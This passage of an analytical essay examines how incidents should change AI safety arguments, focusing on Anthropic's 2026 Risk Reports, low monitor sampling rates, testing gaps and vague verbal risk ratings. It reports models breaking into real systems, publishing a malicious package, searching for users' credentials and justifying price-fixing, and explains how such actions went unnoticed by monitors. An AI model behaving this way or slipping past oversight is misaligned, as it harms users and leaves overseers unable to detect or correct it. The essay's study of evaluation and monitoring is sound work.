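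This only works for changes that someone anticipated. Gohar and colleagues note that such systems need triggers specified in advance and do not handle changes in context. Suppose customers start letting the agent label their databases. This crosses no threshold, but a wrong label is now a much weaker excuse for the agent, because the agent may have applied it. So someone still has to reread the whole argument from time to time.

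### How one missed failure weakens other claims

A failure that slipped past the company's tests is also evidence about the tests. Suppose the company thinks there is an 80% chance that its pre-release tests catch 90% of serious faults, and a 20% chance that they catch only 20%. Before testing, it puts the chance that the agent has a fault that damages backups at 20%. The agent passes, which lowers that chance to about 6%. The company then learns that the same tests missed an unrelated fault, the one behind the wiped database. The chance of a backup fault rises to about 12%, although no customer has reported one.

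The increase is smaller if a specific gap explains the miss. The tests didn't include wrong labels, and that gap might have little to do with backups. But the company has to show this, and the people who wrote the tests may have left out similar things elsewhere.

Anthropic faced this problem after its models broke into real systems. In its September assessment, it admitted that its pre-release auditing had given no warning of misalignment this severe. The auditing had found milder examples, in which Claude Fable 5 justified price-fixing in a business test after earlier calling it unethical, and Claude Mythos Preview searched for users' credentials. So the tests had detected the type of behaviour but not how far a model would take it.

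Anthropic found that it had never tested a hacking exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and had no solution within the permitted scope. It has since added evaluations aimed at the behaviours in the incidents, including a deliberately misconfigured exercise of this kind. It rightly expects that other gaps in its testing remain. A test built from a known incident shows whether that failure has gone away, but it is weak evidence about failures nobody has imagined. The old auditing had also cleared other models. Claude Opus 5 took severely harmful actions in almost a third of runs when Anthropic put it through a rebuilt version of the incident.

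The intrusions also weaken arguments that rely on monitoring. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi (2026) paraphrases the August Risk Report as arguing that a model would have to think about a harmful plan so often that monitors would catch it at least once. He replies that Anthropic did not notice 141,006 test runs with unintended internet access, including three attacks, until it searched its old records.

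Low monitoring rates may explain this. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* puts the incidents in a category of internal traffic of which monitors sampled only 0.2%. If they sampled each action independently, they would have read about three of the roughly 1,400 actions that Claude Mythos 5 took before publishing its malicious package. In a later test, a monitor flagged only about 1% of that model's actions, so the chance of even one alert would have been below 3%. The real sampling may have worked differently, but the lack of an alert was clearly poor evidence that nothing had gone wrong.

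### Anthropic's Risk Reports of February and August 2026

Anthropic publishes Risk Reports every three to six months. Unlike its system cards, which come out with each new model, the reports assess all of its models together with its safeguards. Each report rates several threats in words.

The February edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) rated the risk of sabotage by its models "very low but not negligible". Sabotage here meant tampering with an organisation's systems or decisions in ways that make a later catastrophe more likely. In August, Anthropic raised the rating for the corresponding threat, now called misalignment in high-stakes settings, to "low".

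The August report covers events up to 15 July, but Anthropic published it on 14 August and took some later news into account. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* quotes Anthropic's reason for the change, "recent incident disclosures related to model behavior in cybersecurity evaluations". The quotation does not identify the disclosures, but Anthropic had reported its three intrusions on 30 July and AISI its own incident on 4 August. In the security blog's view, AISI's incident was the main reason. The blog adds that Anthropic had not yet reviewed the transcripts.

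Anthropic also wrote that its arguments "likely still support a designation of 'very low'", so it had lowered its confidence without revising the argument. That was a reasonable response to incidents it had not finished investigating, and better than waiting. But no step in the argument reflects the new doubt, so readers can't tell which finding would bring the rating back down or raise it further.

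The change may also be larger than it looks, because the definition of the threat narrowed. The February definition included innocent mistakes in high-stakes situations, but the August version, as thezvi describes it, excludes honest mistakes. The rating rose even though a narrower threat should normally be less likely.

The other correction concerned chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic uses classifiers to block dangerous requests, but from May 2025 to April 2026 they did not run on the platforms where outside contractors talk to its models and rate their answers. According to The Next Web, about 50,000 people had roughly 133 million exchanges on those platforms. A setting meant for internal use had switched off the blocking and the logging of flagged traffic, so the absence of flags over those eleven months was not evidence of safety.

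Claude Sonnet 5 flagged 1,197 of the old transcripts as high risk when Anthropic used it to search them. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from red-teaming, in which people try to provoke harmful answers as part of their job. Staff read the remaining 62 and a random sample of 30 red-teaming transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

This is fairly reassuring, but Anthropic thinks one of its vendors could probably have hired a malicious person for a red-teaming role, and such a person would have been hardest to notice among the red-teaming transcripts. The search flagged 378 of these (a figure obtained by subtraction), and staff read only about 8% of them. If one of the 378 was malicious, there was about a 92% chance that the sample left it out.

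Anthropic now says that the risk in February was "low", not "very low but not negligible", as it had published for weapons of known kinds. The gap was an undercutting defeater because the February argument had not considered the contractors' platforms at all, although nobody found that a contractor had misused a model. As in the backup example, Anthropic also concluded from the missed fault that there was "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us".

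The August report includes a review of its draft by Mythos 5, which pointed out its own conflict of interest. Mythos 5 found part of the report more reassuring than the record supported, partly because a mechanism for keeping certain data out of training had failed repeatedly and some evaluations had leaked into the training data. Such a leak weakens every claim based on the leaked tests, because a model may do well on a test it has already seen. Anthropic called the criticism fair but published the report without addressing it in more detail.

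### What verbal ratings can show

Anthropic has used words to rate the risk from its models' misaligned actions since its pilot report (2025) on Claude Opus 4. Its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) gives another rating for Claude Mythos Preview.

| Assessment | Rating |
|---|---|
| 2025 pilot report | "Very low, but not completely negligible" |
| February 2026 Risk Report | "Very low but not negligible" |
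| April 2026 update on Mythos Preview | "Very low, but higher than for previous models" |
| August 2026 Risk Report | "Low" |

In its April rating, Anthropic kept the main label the same even though it thought the risk had risen. The label changed after the risk rose again between April and August, and nobody outside the company can tell which of the two increases was larger. Thezvi points out that "very low", "low" and "medium" have no strict definitions. A step from one to the next could mean that the risk grew by half or a hundredfold.

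He also found a logical problem in the August report. It rates the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment as "low", and that risk is part of the overall risk. The whole cannot be smaller than one of its parts, so the overall risk could not have been "very low" even before the cybersecurity incidents. Anthropic would probably have noticed this if it had used numbers.

Labels are also easy to misremember. One of the ratings covers automated research and development, the risk that AI rapidly speeds up technical progress. The security blog reports that this rating "stays" at "low", but February's table has "very low". The February rating also rested on weaker evidence than its wording suggests. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that most of the relevant evaluations had become too easy to be informative, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 of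 its staff.

A judgement can also stay the same because the standard has moved. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons used to cover AI that could "significantly help" dangerous groups. According to The Next Web, it now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts. In its August report, Anthropic accepts that its models may help such groups significantly, but concludes that they do not meet the new threshold. The new wording may be better, but readers who see only that the models remain below the threshold will miss the change.

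One argument for using words instead of numbers is that nobody has data on how often AI causes catastrophes, so a figure such as 0.3% would suggest a precision that no one has. Even in the much simpler case of the wiped database, reasonable inputs put the claim's probability anywhere from 0.15 to 0.88 on the first day. According to the security blog, the labels are the least interesting part of the August report, and the incident descriptions, which make specific statements that could turn out to be false, are better.

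The labels still matter if people act on them, and outsiders can't easily see what the higher rating changed. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company was not broadly slowing its development.

A company can show how much a report counted without claiming to know the total risk. For example, it could say that it now judges a certain kind of failure to be two to five times as likely as it did before the incident, name the step of its argument that the incident weakened, and list the test results that would reverse the change. The invented company has exposure data, so it can be more exact. It can tell customers that one confirmed violation, the wiped database, raised its bound on the risk from 1.00 to 1.58 in 100,000 sessions. Calling the risk "low" both before and after the incident would not show them that the evidence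 had changed.
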